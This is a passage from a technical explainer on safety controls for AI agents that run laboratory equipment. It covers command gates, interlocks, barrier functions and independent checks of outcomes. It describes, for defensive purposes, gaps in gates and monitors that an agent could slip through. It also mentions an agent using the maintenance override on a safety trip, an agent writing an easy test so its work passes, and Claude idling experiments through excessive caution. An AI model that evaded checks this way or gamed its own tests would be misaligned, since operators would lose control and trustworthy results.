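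The plate reader had no programming interface, only windows on a screen, so its driver had to work through those. A limit in such a driver restricts an agent that sends commands through it, but not a person who clicks the same button by hand or an agent that can operate the screen directly.

### Gates that check each command

A driver typically checks one value at a time, but researchers at Duke University wanted to let an agent write whole experiments for their trapped-ion apparatus, which holds single charged atoms in electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate they placed between the agent and the equipment. ARTIQ is the control system that times the laser pulses and voltages to the nanosecond.

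The gate forwards a call only if it carries an authorization token bound to the call's exact contents. If the agent obtained a token for a script that dispenses 50 mL and then changed the volume to 500 mL, the token would no longer match. A token from the automatic review works only once, even if the agent tries to use it for two calls at the same moment.

To get a token, the agent submits its script for automatic review. A first check searches the code for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would reach the host computer. The gate then runs the script on a separate computer, in a simulation that replaces every device with a software model. The simulation lists every operation the script would perform, including each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse. The gate compares these values with the limits the operator has set for each device and blocks the script if any value exceeds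 its limit. If the script uses a device with no configured limits, or the simulation is inconclusive, the gate blocks the script and refers it to a person.

A person must approve the most sensitive operations directly. Turning off the trap's radio-frequency field, for instance, releases all the ions and forces a full reload. Instruments outside the simulation also need a token issued by a person, which can cover a set number of repeat uses. The team kept two hazardous devices away from the agent. The gate rejects any script that accesses the oxygen supply, and the oven that produces the atoms has no connection to the agent. Leaving the oven unconnected is the stronger protection, because a software error in the gate can't give the agent access to it.

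The gate's automatic decision does not involve a language model. The same script and limits always produce the same result, and misleading text in a log or error message can't change it. The team designed the gate for an agent that makes mistakes, not for a determined attacker, and their own attempts to bypass it revealed gaps that remain open.

Even when it works perfectly, the gate doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense. The simulation lists what the electronics will do but doesn't model how light acts on the atoms, so a meaningless sequence can pass every check. Wang and colleagues expect the agent to notice such errors from its results. That is reasonable for laser pulses on an ion, because the laboratory can reload a lost ion, but less reasonable for the reagent in the vessel.

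Scripts that branch on a measurement are also hard to check. During the check, the simulated light detector always returns a count of zero, so the gate examines only the path the script takes after a zero. Suppose an agent wrote a script for the vessel that doses 50 mL, looks for the expected dip in temperature and doses again if there is none. If the simulated probe always shows a dip, the list of operations contains one dose. On the real vessel, a badly placed probe could miss the dip and cause a second dose. Checking every path soon becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no measurements allow about a million paths. The Duke gate rejects scripts when it recognises this kind of branching, which restricts the agent to sequences fixed in advance. It can miss the branching if the code passes the measurement through intermediate variables.

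Conditions can also change between the check and the action. The gate stores its approval of each script that passes, so that an identical script doesn't need another simulation, and the approval doesn't expire. If the operator later tightens a limit, an old script can still run under the old limit until the operator deletes the stored approval by hand. Repeating the simulation would solve this but take some time. It wouldn't help if a stirrer stalls after the gate has approved the dose. For that, an interlock has to check the stirrer when the pump starts and keep checking while the pump runs.

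### Designs with less control for the model

The Duke agent writes code that runs on the equipment. Other laboratories and companies give the language model less to do, so a wrong conclusion can affect less.

One option is to have the agent monitor the equipment and ask a person before intervening. At the University of Washington, an agent monitors qPCR, a procedure that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the system recognises the pattern in the growth curve and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher says yes, it halts the reaction and moves the instrument to a 4 °C hold. Anthropic's one-line summary of the project omits this step and describes the agent as halting the procedure by itself. The difference matters for safety because a wrong suggestion takes only a moment of the researcher's attention, whereas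 a wrong halt could ruin the run.

A strict observer would have no write access to the equipment, so it couldn't even halt the reaction. It could fail only by missing events or raising false alarms, and a missed event can be serious if people have stopped looking at the instrument because the agent is watching it.

In a supervisory design, the model proposes an action and ordinary software decides whether and how to carry it out. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, demonstrated this with its scheduling software, LINQ. A robotic arm went to collect a rack of tubes, but the rack was not there. LINQ used Claude to diagnose the problem, and cameras confirmed that the rack was missing. Once the rack was located, Claude proposed picking it up from the centrifuge, placing it on the scanner and retrying the scan. LINQ assessed the proposal, rescheduled the run and carried out the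 steps without an operator. Automata attributes roughly 80% of the errors involving its robotic arm to misplaced labware.

The protection in this design depends on the assessment, which Automata's public description doesn't explain. It is easy to check that the arm can reach the centrifuge, but more important to check that the centrifuge has stopped spinning, which requires a sensor or an interlock on the lid. If LINQ only confirmed that each proposed step was a valid command, the design would be little safer than letting the model control the arm directly.

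Another option is to use the agent to develop a program and remove it before the program runs. At QuEra, Claude tried out ways to recover a test laser after it lost its exact frequency, and wrote a controller to do this. The controller is a fixed program that people can inspect, and no model makes decisions while it runs. noze considers this pattern the most solid part of the published MHS trials. Removing the model eliminates one source of surprises, and engineers can test the same program hundreds of times. But fixed programs can also fail dangerously, as the Therac-25's software did, so the controller still needs limits outside itself.

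The agent also has to work on real equipment while it develops the program, and this is when it tries the most unusual actions. QuEra had Claude tune twelve interacting settings of the laser's feedback loop, which took roughly 12,500 evaluations. Software detected every setting that made the laser lose its lock and reverted it, and none of the trials made the laser jump to another wavelength. Trial and reversal works well here because a lost lock does no lasting damage. It would be unsuitable for finding out how fast the reagent can go into the vessel, because a bad trial there could do damage that can't be reversed.

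Claude often paused QuEra's experiments to await confirmation before steps it considered slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night. The QuEra team preferred too much caution to too little. But that caution came from the model, and it might be absent with a different model or a differently worded request. Firm limits let the owner approve a range of harmless actions in advance, so the agent has to wait for a person only before acting outside that range.

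### Control barrier functions

A plain limit permits any command until the equipment reaches it, so it works poorly for equipment that can't stop immediately, such as an oil bath with a heavy metal heater. A control barrier function instead reduces how fast the equipment may approach its limit as it gets closer.

*Safe-SDL* proposes this method for self-driving laboratories. An engineer first chooses a function h(x) of the equipment's state x that is positive in safe conditions, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The rule then requires every command to satisfy

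dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further. If the condition always holds, equipment that starts in the safe region stays there.

A filter between the agent and the heater applies the rule. It passes safe requests unchanged and replaces any other request with the closest permitted command, measured by squared difference.

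Take an oil bath with a limit of 100 °C. Let T be its temperature and u the rate of heating in °C per minute. A suitable function is h = 100 − T, the distance to the limit, so dh/dt = −u. With α(h) = 0.1h, the rule becomes

u ≤ 0.1(100 − T).

Suppose the agent asks for 3 °C per minute every time.

| Oil temperature | Fastest heating allowed | What the heater receives |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 4 °C per minute | 3 °C per minute |
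| 70 °C | 3 °C per minute | 3 °C per minute |
| 90 °C | 1 °C per minute | 1 °C per minute |
| 99 °C | 0.1 °C per minute | 0.1 °C per minute |

If the agent keeps requesting 3 °C per minute from 90 °C onwards, the gap to 100 °C after t minutes is 10e^(−0.1t) °C. The oil reaches 96.3 °C after 10 minutes and 99 °C after 23, but it never reaches 100 °C. The last few degrees take longer than they would at the rate the agent requested.

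The guarantee holds only if every safe state has a permitted command. If a reaction in the bath adds 1.5 °C per minute at 90 °C, where the rule limits the total rise to 1 °C per minute, the equipment has to cool by at least 0.5 °C per minute. If it can cool by only 0.3 °C per minute, the filter has no permitted command to send. An engineer has to rule this out beforehand, either by showing that the cooling is strong enough or by having the filter start slowing the temperature rise earlier.

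The calculation also assumes continuous measurement and control, but laboratory commands come in separate steps, as *Safe-SDL* acknowledges. In the example, if the software allows heating at 1 °C per minute at 90 °C and doesn't recalculate for 15 minutes, the oil can reach 105 °C. The software has to recalculate at least every 10 minutes, whatever the starting temperature, and a sensible designer would have it recalculate every few seconds.

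A wrong reading is the more serious weakness. Suppose the oil is at 98 °C but the probe has slipped out and reads 60 °C. The filter calculates a permitted rate of 4 °C per minute and allows the agent's request for 3 °C per minute. The oil crosses 100 °C 40 seconds later and continues to heat, even though the filter's arithmetic is correct at every step. If the probe instead always reads 5 °C low, the overshoot is smaller, but the filter will still let the oil rise slowly to 105 °C.

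An engineer can allow for a known error by lowering the limit, for example to 98 °C if the probe is accurate to within 2 °C. This doesn't work for a probe that has fallen out, because its error has no upper bound. The Therac-25 had the same problem when its saturated detectors caused the console to show an underdose. Better mathematics in the filter can't correct such an error, so protection against a bad probe needs a second measurement.

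### Safety instrumented systems

In a process plant, that second measurement belongs to the safety instrumented system. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, covers them from the first hazard study to the last test. Each protective function links a sensor, a logic device and a final element, such as a valve or switch, that acts on the process.

For the heated vessel, the chain could start with a dedicated probe and end with a switch in the heater's power supply and a valve in the reagent line. If the probe reads 95 °C or more, or its signal is lost, the logic cuts the heater, closes the reagent valve and opens the cooling valve, but leaves the stirrer running. The trip stays in force even after the temperature falls, until a person has found the cause and reset it. Designers commonly make the interlock need power to keep the heater on, so that the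 heater also shuts off if the logic device fails or a wire breaks.

Sharing a valve between the trip and the ordinary controls undermines their separation as much as sharing a probe does. So does sharing a power supply, if losing it leaves the trip unable to act. The same principle applies to the agent's permissions. The agent may read the safety system's temperature to spot a disagreement between the two probes, but it should have no way to change the trip point, reset the trip or switch on the override that technicians use during maintenance. An agent trying to finish a job may be especially prone to using the override, because the trip keeps stopping its work.

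Even a separate trip can fail, usually without any sign. A switch with welded contacts behaves normally until it has to open. IEC 61511 therefore rates a protective function by its average probability of failing when needed, using ratings called safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the trip reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
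| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The probability depends heavily on how often someone tests the trip. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected between tests, and T the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the trip has failed is close to zero. After a time t it is about λt, as long as that number is small, and just before the next test it is about λT. The average over the whole interval is therefore about

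λT / 2.

Suppose the complete chain has λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, or roughly one every 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly testing gives an average of 0.0088, or about one failure in 114 demands, which falls in level 2. If the owner tests the same hardware only every three years, the average rises to 0.026, or about one failure in 38 demands, which is level 1. Reaching a level also depends on other conditions, such as how the manufacturer developed the components.

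The formula assumes that a test finds every failure and that any repair is quick. The test therefore has to cover the whole chain from probe to switch, for instance by warming the probe in a separate bath and checking that the heater's power goes off. Feeding a false 95 °C into the logic would leave the probe and the switch untested.

Duplicating the chain helps, but less so when one fault can disable both copies. For example, two probes on the same bracket will both come out of the liquid if the bracket slips. If either of two identical chains can trip the process and their failures are independent, the average probability that both have failed is about (λT)²/3, or 0.0001 with yearly testing. If one failure in ten affects both chains at once, the probability is closer to 0.001, almost ten times higher.

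An agent can also weaken a safety instrumented system without touching it, by relying on it too often. The table above applies to trips needed no more than about once a year, but an agent searching for the fastest recipe may push the vessel to the trip point every week. For trips needed that often, the standard sets the level by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour qualifies for only level 1, even with the yearly tests that were enough for level 2 when trips were rarely needed. The owner should therefore investigate every trip and stop an agent that regularly causes them.

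Few laboratories will install equipment to IEC 61511 for a one-litre vessel. A simple over-temperature cut-out with its own sensor follows the same principle, as long as someone occasionally heats it to check that it works.

### Combinations of permitted commands

Even when all of these protections work, individually acceptable commands can combine to put the equipment in a dangerous condition. The vessel's heater is allowed to reach 80 °C, its pump to deliver 50 mL and its cooling valve to close fully, because each is normal at some point in the job. Together, these commands can leave a hot vessel with all the reagent in it and no cooling, and the reaction can run away. Each driver would accept its command because it has no information about the other two devices.

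The Duke apparatus has a similar problem with laser power. Several channels can feed the same beam, and each can be within its own limit while the total is too high for whatever the beam hits. Wang and colleagues leave the operator to write a limit for the total power. The gate enforces that limit if it exists but doesn't detect that it is missing. The gate also checks only the values each script commands, not those left over from an earlier script. On the vessel, one script could close the cooling valve and a second could then heat and dose, and the gate would pass both.

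Repeated commands to a single device can cause the same problem. The plan to add the reagent in five portions works only if each portion reacts before the next is added. A pump limit of 10 mL per command does not ensure this, because the agent could send all five commands within a minute, leaving enough unreacted reagent in the vessel to heat the mixture past the danger point. The limit has to cap the amount of unreacted reagent in the vessel, or at least impose a minimum wait between portions.

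Process engineers write interlocks for specific hazards because nobody can write a rule for every combination of devices. Twenty devices form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, most of them harmless. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would cause deviations such as "no flow" or "more temperature", and what would follow from each. For the vessel, the team would soon identify the loss of cooling during a dose as a hazard. A single interlock could then allow the reagent pump to run only while the stirrer is turning, cooling water is flowing and the liquid is between 75 and 85 °C. The interlock should use a flow meter, not the position of the cooling valve, to confirm that water is flowing.

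A rule like this has to run somewhere that receives readings from all the devices, such as a small separate controller that can cut power to the pump. The public descriptions of MHS mostly cover limits that each device declares for itself. Carnegie Mellon's system kept everything still while the plate reader was busy, so it must have combined information from several instruments. No public account explains which layer did this, or whether the standard would give another laboratory the same protection or the laboratory would have to write its own rule.

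Even a complete set of interlocks protects mainly people and equipment. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that an agent can use up a unique sample or spoil a comparison group while every machine stays within its range. At Carnegie Mellon, the agent discarded a plate and changed the concentration range without human input, as its designers intended. Device limits had no bearing on whether it should have done either. To protect the samples, their owner has to limit their use as well, for example by allowing the agent two spare plates and locking the freezer that holds the rest.

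## Confirming a physical outcome by independent measurement

Interlocks can block a dangerous command, but they don't show whether a permitted command worked. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania relied on an indicator light to tell whether a valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and the misleading light contributed to the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power.

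On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped, and the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened as designed to let out steam. About ten seconds later, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the electrical signal to open the valve was on. Coolant escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes before someone closed a second valve in the same line, and about half of the reactor core melted.

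Better evidence was available. The pipe below the valve was at about 140 °C, and the plant's emergency procedure treated 93 °C as a sign of an open valve. The operators discounted the reading because a valve there already leaked slightly and the pipe usually ran hot. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping coolant were on a panel behind the main controls. Another gauge showed the water level rising in one tank of the cooling system because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into it. The operators thought the whole system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it.

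The relief-valve indicator light at Three Mile Island drew on the same signal as the valve, so it could not reveal a fault downstream of that signal. After the 1979 accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to give operators a direct indication of relief-valve position, from either a detector on the valve or a measurement of flow in the discharge pipe. The general rule is to measure a command's effect by a path that doesn't share the command's failures.

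A short formula shows how much the independence is worth:

P(false accept) = P(action fails) × P(check passes, given that the action failed).

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 doses and one in 50 fails. Return codes indicate success for nearly every failed dose, so about 20 failed doses are recorded as good. A measurement that catches 95% of failures would miss only one of them. Adding a second, equally good measurement would reduce the rate to one missed failure per 20,000 doses, but only if the two measurements tend to miss different failures.

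In software, a command and the reading meant to confirm it can easily share a path by accident. An agent that sets a heater to 80 °C and then reads "80" may have read back the setpoint, not the temperature. Some drivers return a stored value without contacting the device. Pump software often calculates the "volume delivered" from the number of turns it commanded. A digital twin can show a valve as open only because it received the same "open" command as the real valve. Xu and colleagues give a similar example from robotics, where a success flag only implies that a gripper made contact as intended, while a calibrated force sensor makes the contact observable.

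### From command to verdict

The same procedure works for almost any command:

1. Read the starting value, and confirm that the action can still change it.
2. Send the command and note the time.
3. Wait for the expected response time.
4. Check the position of the device, such as the valve or gripper.
5. Check the effect on the process, as a change from the starting value.
6. Wait again and check that the effect has persisted.
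7. Report success, failure or unknown.

The starting value matters because a vessel that already contains 50 mL of reagent from an earlier attempt would otherwise pass the check even if nothing was added. At Three Mile Island, a record of the leaking pipe's usual temperature would have made the 140 °C reading much harder for operators to dismiss.

Choosing the response time takes some care, because sensors lag behind the process. After a sudden change, a simple temperature probe has registered a fraction

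1 − e^(−t/τ)

of it at time t, where τ is the probe's time constant. If τ is 20 seconds, the probe shows 63% of the change after 20 seconds and 95% after a minute. Ten seconds after a full dose went in all at once, this probe would show only about 1.1 °C of the expected dip of almost 3 °C. Software that read it then might conclude that less than half the dose had arrived, and order more.

Waiting too long can make a reading misleading. The heater would erase the dip within a minute or so, and other causes, such as evaporation, would have more time to change the reading. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that when the laboratory-automation company Tetsuwan Scientific measured 9,143 dispenses to model the precision of its pipetting, roughly a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates.

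### Checking the dose

A switch on the valve, a flow meter in the reagent line and the balance under the vessel can all check the 50 mL dose. Before the command, the switch reads "closed", the flow total is zero and the balance reads 4,212.0 g. The pump then runs at 1 mL per second. If the switch doesn't change to "open" within a second, the software stops the pump before pressure builds up in the line.

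After 50 seconds the pump stops and the valve closes. The balance needs about ten seconds to settle, so the software reads it 60 seconds after the command and again at 90 seconds, within the two-minute deadline. The dose passes if both readings show a gain of 49.5 to 50.5 g and the flow total agrees. If the flow meter is accurate to 1 mL and the balance to 0.5 g, the two can differ by as much as 1.5 g even when nothing is wrong.

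The stirrer shakes the balance, so the software should average the readings over several seconds. The hoses must hang slack, since a stiff hose can carry part of the vessel's weight. The flow through the cooling jacket should be the same at each reading, because a jacket that fills with water during the dose could add more weight than the reagent.

| What happened | Valve switch | Flow total | Weight gained | Verdict |
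|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose delivered | Opens, then closes | 50 mL | 50 g | Success |
| Valve stuck shut | Stays closed | 0 mL | 0 g | Failure |
| Valve broken off its actuator while shut | Opens, then closes | 0 mL | 0 g | Failure |
| Line partly clogged | Opens, then closes | 31 mL | 31 g | Failure |
| Valve doesn't seal after the dose | Opens, then closes | 50 mL, still rising | 50 g, then 53 g | Failure |
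| Tube slipped out of the vessel | Opens, then closes | 50 mL | 0 g | Unknown |
| Balance frozen | Opens, then closes | 50 mL | 0 g | Unknown |
| Wrong bottle connected | Opens, then closes | 50 mL | 50 g | Success, wrongly |

The switch is the fastest of the three instruments but provides the weakest evidence. When mounted on the actuator, it can register movement even if the valve has broken off. The flow meter can detect that fault and a clog, but not a slipped tube, because the reagent still passes through the meter before spilling onto the bench. Only the balance measures what reached the vessel. A valve that doesn't seal would pass the check at 60 seconds, but the reading at 90 seconds would reveal the fault.

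A slipped tube and a frozen balance give the same readings, although the vessel has no reagent in the first case and a full dose in the second. An empty bottle can also give these readings, because air can spin some flow meters. The software should therefore report the outcome as "unknown" and not repeat the dose.

None of the instruments can detect that the wrong bottle was used. The temperature dip wouldn't reveal it either, because another watery liquid at 20 °C would cool the vessel just as much. Detecting this error requires measuring the reagent itself, for example its conductivity, or at least scanning a barcode on the bottle.

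### Actions that start, continue and finish

A check at the end is enough for a one-minute dose, but a long action can start properly and fail halfway. *AutoLab* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where researchers submit experiments over the internet and mobile robots carry them out in a room full of Wi-Fi equipment. For wireless scans, network traffic and changes to the Wi-Fi transmitters, the platform distinguishes between actions that have started, are still running, and have reached their outcome. For example, a robot might begin sending traffic and then stop when the program crashes. The platform doesn't treat a change to a transmitter as real just because the command returned without an error, so it also collects later reports of the transmitter's condition where these are available.

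The vessel's stirrer also needs an independent check. It can start when commanded and stall five minutes later, and the liquid may not be mixed even if the stirrer keeps turning. Heating takes at least eight minutes, but the software can detect a fault sooner. A 500-watt heater should bring the litre from 20 to about 34 °C in the first two minutes. If the probe still reads 20 °C by then, either the heater isn't working or the probe isn't in the liquid, and in both cases the software should cut the power.

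AutoLab's robots are built from cheap parts and their wheels slip, so how long a motor has run is poor evidence of where a robot is. After each move, the robot uses its cameras to look for coded markers around the room. It sends its observations to a central program, which holds the map and calculates the robot's position. A program separate from the robot therefore checks each move.

In one overnight run, a robot completed 119 moves. The program accepted 110 at the first check and nine after a correction. One of the nine had ended 20.9 cm from its target, beyond the 15 cm threshold for a correction, and a small additional movement reduced the error to 6.5 cm. The whole process took 71 seconds. The platform leaves 180 seconds between moves so that a correction can finish before the next move starts.

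Six hours into a planned twelve-hour run, the robot crossed a doorway and reported that it had finished the move. Its cameras had picked up only two markers, and only one was usable, so the program couldn't calculate a position. The program stopped the run rather than assume that the robot was where the plan put it, and the remaining six hours were lost. The robot may well have been in the right place, but the next command would have moved it from a position that nobody had confirmed. The platform can also request another look at the markers before stopping a run, which is worth trying because it takes so little time.

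Chen and colleagues caution that the counts come from a single run. The 6.5 cm figure comes from the same cameras and map that guided the correction, so if the map had a marker in the wrong place, the robot could drive to the wrong spot and the check would still pass. Someone checking the robot's position with a tape measure would find the error.

### Checking the sensors

A sensor can fail as easily as a valve, so software should test a reading before using it. A range test rejects values that the equipment can't produce. Many industrial sensors send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. Because the lowest reading is sent as 4 milliamps, the test can distinguish a broken wire, which carries no current, from a low reading.

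A rate test rejects changes that are too fast. The heater can warm the litre by only about 7 °C per minute, so a jump of 20 °C in one second means something has happened to the probe. Frozen values are harder to recognize. A working probe in a stirred liquid usually wanders by a few hundredths of a degree, so a reading that stays the same to the last digit for five minutes suggests that the software is repeating an old value. This test has to suit the instrument, because a display that rounds to whole degrees can correctly stay at 80. Checking when the sensor took the reading also helps.

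A probe that always reads 5 °C low passes all of these tests. Detecting that error requires calibration or another sensor. If two probes disagree, at least one is wrong, but the software can't tell which from the readings alone. With three probes, it can use the median (the middle value). If they read 80.1, 80.3 and 140 °C, the median is 80.3 °C, while the average would be a useless 100.1 °C.

A median suits a controller, which needs a temperature, but a trip needs a yes or no, so engineers have the sensors vote. Suppose that at any moment each probe independently has a 1% chance of being stuck at a low value and a 2% chance of reading falsely high.

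| Probes that must read high to cause a trip | Chance of missing a real overheat | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 4% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

With two probes, an engineer has to choose between guarding against missed dangers and guarding against false trips. Two-out-of-three voting guards well against both, which is why it is common in process plants.

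These figures don't hold if one cause affects several sensors at once. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air. Workers had rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier without protecting the sensors, and water inside two of them froze during the flight. Both stuck at almost the same angle, so the flight computers rejected the third, which was working. When the crew tested the automatic stall protection at low altitude, it didn't act because it depended on the two stuck sensors.

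Identical sensors are especially vulnerable to failing together because they share a design, a maker and often a maintenance routine. Using different kinds of sensor helps, but a single physical cause can still make them fail together. noze reports that when Genentech tested its protein-measuring robots, bubbles in the samples distorted the volume that the pipette drew up, disrupted the liquid-level sensors and corrupted the final optical reading. If a laboratory had used the optical reading to confirm the volume, the bubbles would have affected both measurements.

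Another option is to estimate a quantity from different variables. For example, if a power meter on the heater shows 500 watts for five minutes, the heater has used 150 kilojoules, enough to warm a litre of water from 20 to about 56 °C before heat losses. If one probe reads 53 °C and the other 24 °C, the estimate is strong evidence for the first reading. It is too rough to reveal a drift of 2 °C, and it's wrong if the vessel doesn't hold a litre. But it doesn't depend on the probes, so whatever disabled them is unlikely to have affected it. Mass balances provide a similar check for materials.

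Fixed code should run these tests and combine their results, so that the agent can't explain away the one conflicting sensor reading the way the operators at Three Mile Island explained away the hot pipe.

### A laser that only looks locked

QuEra's laser controller, a fixed program that Claude wrote, needs two different measurements to confirm one result. Several layers of feedback keep the lasers that control the atoms in QuEra's quantum computers within about a kilohertz of their target frequency, as the computers require. A large disturbance can push a laser beyond the range that the feedback can correct, which breaks the lock. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore it, and at night used to have to drive to the laboratory to do so.

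Filters inside the laser favour certain separate frequencies, called modes. A hard enough knock can leave the laser in a competing mode, and returning the adjustment to its old setting doesn't bring it back. Reading back the setting therefore wouldn't show whether the laser is at the right frequency. To recover, the controller has to sweep the coarsest adjustment past a threshold and then quickly ease off so that the laser settles in the right mode.

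The controller reports success only when the signal from an optical cavity, a set of mirrors that resonates with the laser light, shows a lock and the absolute wavelength matches the target. Both checks are needed because the cavity signal can look normal in the wrong mode, and a wavelength close to the target doesn't show that the lock is holding.

QuEra tested the controller on seven classes of disturbance, including blocked beams, vibration and electrical noise, with 100 timed trials of each. The controller received no information about what had gone wrong. It brought the laser back to its target in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the wavelength had not changed, and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults. All five failures had the same cause, a condition of the test rig that QuEra doesn't specify. In each of them, the controller did not report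 success, and the laser was back on target before the next trial.

Only a failed recovery can produce a false accept, so the evidence that the controller never makes one comes from the final outcomes of those five trials, not all 700. A check that wrongly passed a third of all failures would still get five in a row right about 13% of the time. The controller probably also rejected wrong modes during successful recoveries, which would be further evidence, but QuEra doesn't count those rejections. It also doesn't describe a second instrument that verified the wavelength readings. If the wavelength reference were off, the controller could guide the laser to the wrong mode and then confirm it.

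The team chose the disturbances, and a program can do well on the kinds of fault it was developed against, so unplanned faults are a useful additional test. QuEra kept the test laser in a working laboratory with people walking past, and over several weeks the laser spontaneously jumped to another mode 43 times. The controller recovered it every time, but these jumps test only one kind of fault.

No model runs during a recovery, so the 99.3% figure measures the program's reliability, not how reliably Claude would recover the laser if it made each decision live. People also decided what counted as proof, which matters because an agent that writes both the program and the test can pass by writing an easy test. QuEra's laser specialist more than once stopped Claude from pursuing results that looked right but were wrong. According to noze, Claude also couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware.

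An earlier, handwritten recovery script worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. The 58% figure comes from noze's summary of the partner accounts published with Anthropic's announcement; QuEra's post gives no success rate for the script. QuEra reports that four specialists took two to three weeks to write it, while Anthropic's version gives several months. This discrepancy affects the estimate of how much work the agent saved, but not how well the new controller performs.

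After Claude also tuned the feedback loop, the laser ran unattended for about 19 hours without dropping out. At the earlier rate of 1.6 drops an hour, it would have dropped out about 30 times, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the noise reduction is less clear. QuEra reports a fivefold drop in residual frequency noise, while Anthropic reports a laser roughly ten times quieter, with the feedback loop's error falling from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests that the two may have measured different quantities.

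The tenfold figure is weaker evidence in any case, because Claude was adjusting the settings to reduce that number. A feedback loop's own error signal can look excellent while the result is poor. For example, a heater controlled by a probe that reads low will run too hot even when the error signal is near zero. An out-of-loop measurement, taken with an instrument that the controller doesn't use, can reveal this kind of error.

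QuEra made such a measurement of the laser's noise. The specialist first retuned the laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings. The two sets of settings performed equally well over most of the range, but near 220 kilohertz the manual tune left a resonance, where the feedback made the laser noisier than it would have been with no lock. The instruments that a specialist normally watches don't show this resonance. Claude's settings suppressed it roughly a thousandfold, and a measure of the laser's frequency spread fell from 58 to 21 kilohertz.

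The comparison involved one specialist and one laser. Claude's advantage may have come more from measurement than from judgment, because its procedure recalculated the full noise spectrum after every adjustment, while a specialist tuning by eye can reduce noise in one band and miss a problem in another. A specialist who could see the full spectrum might also have found the resonance.

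## Judging robot tasks from cameras

QuEra could confirm that its laser was locked because instruments exist for measuring light. Many robot tasks, such as setting a cup upright or tightening a cap, have no equivalent instrument for checking the result. An engineer could build a sensor for each, but every new task would need another. A camera can cover many tasks, but it only produces images, so the system also needs a way to judge whether they show success.

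Many robot arms now run a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cap on the bottle" into movements. The policy usually doesn't report whether the movements worked. Engineers therefore add a separate judge. The judge checks only the task in the instruction, so engineers need another way to monitor people and the rest of the bench.

### Three ways to judge a task

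The most direct method is to ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) gives such a model the task instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. The software converts the model's scores for the answers "true" and "false" into a probability of success. Each verdict takes about a quarter of a second, and a thousand cost about $0.19 in computing. However, the model judges an attempt after it ends, when the robot may already have dropped an object.

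A monitor works while the robot is still moving. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier monitor called SAFE, which reads the policy's hidden state, the numbers the policy computes before choosing a movement. A small network, trained on runs labelled as successes or failures, turns these numbers into a risk score at every step. The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that take less computation: how unusual the hidden state is, and whether successive plans contradict each other. Unusual states gave earlier but less accurate warnings than contradictory plans, and only the combination was reliable across tasks.

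Using a policy's hidden states requires access to its internals. A monitor can instead use a world model, which predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned movements. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of forecast with a judge of the current image. In one set of simulated tasks, adding the forecast raised balanced accuracy only from 74% to 77%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures classified correctly, so guessing scores 50%. However, the forecast also moved the average first alarm from 45% of the way through a failed run to 33%, with missed failures counted as 100%. The earlier warning could matter more than the extra accuracy if the arm is holding a full beaker.

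A programmer can also write the success condition as code. To check that a cup is upright on a table, the software takes 3D points from a depth camera, picks out the cup's points, fits a cylinder to them and calculates how far its axis leans. The rule might pass any cup that leans less than 5° and has its base within 3 mm of the table. People can read and test such a rule, but its accuracy is limited by the measurement. If a bottle's thread rises 3 mm per turn, a cap that is a quarter-turn loose sits only 0.75 mm too high, which a depth camera accurate to 1 mm can't detect. The software may also need a learned model to find the cup.

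*RAFAIL* (2026) is similar to this approach, but it learns its rules. It uses 3D points to represent relationships, such as the one between an object and its target, and looks for unusual relationships. On three real-robot tasks, it reached 73.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested.

### Learning from staged failures

Real failures are expensive to collect and sometimes dangerous. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates failures by altering successful demonstrations in one of seven ways. For example, the gripper might fail to close, let the object slip, turn to the wrong angle or pick up the wrong object. The resulting dataset has 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks. Each image is a grid with a row for each camera and a column for each stage of the task. The model has to determine whether the current step succeeded and explain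 any failure.

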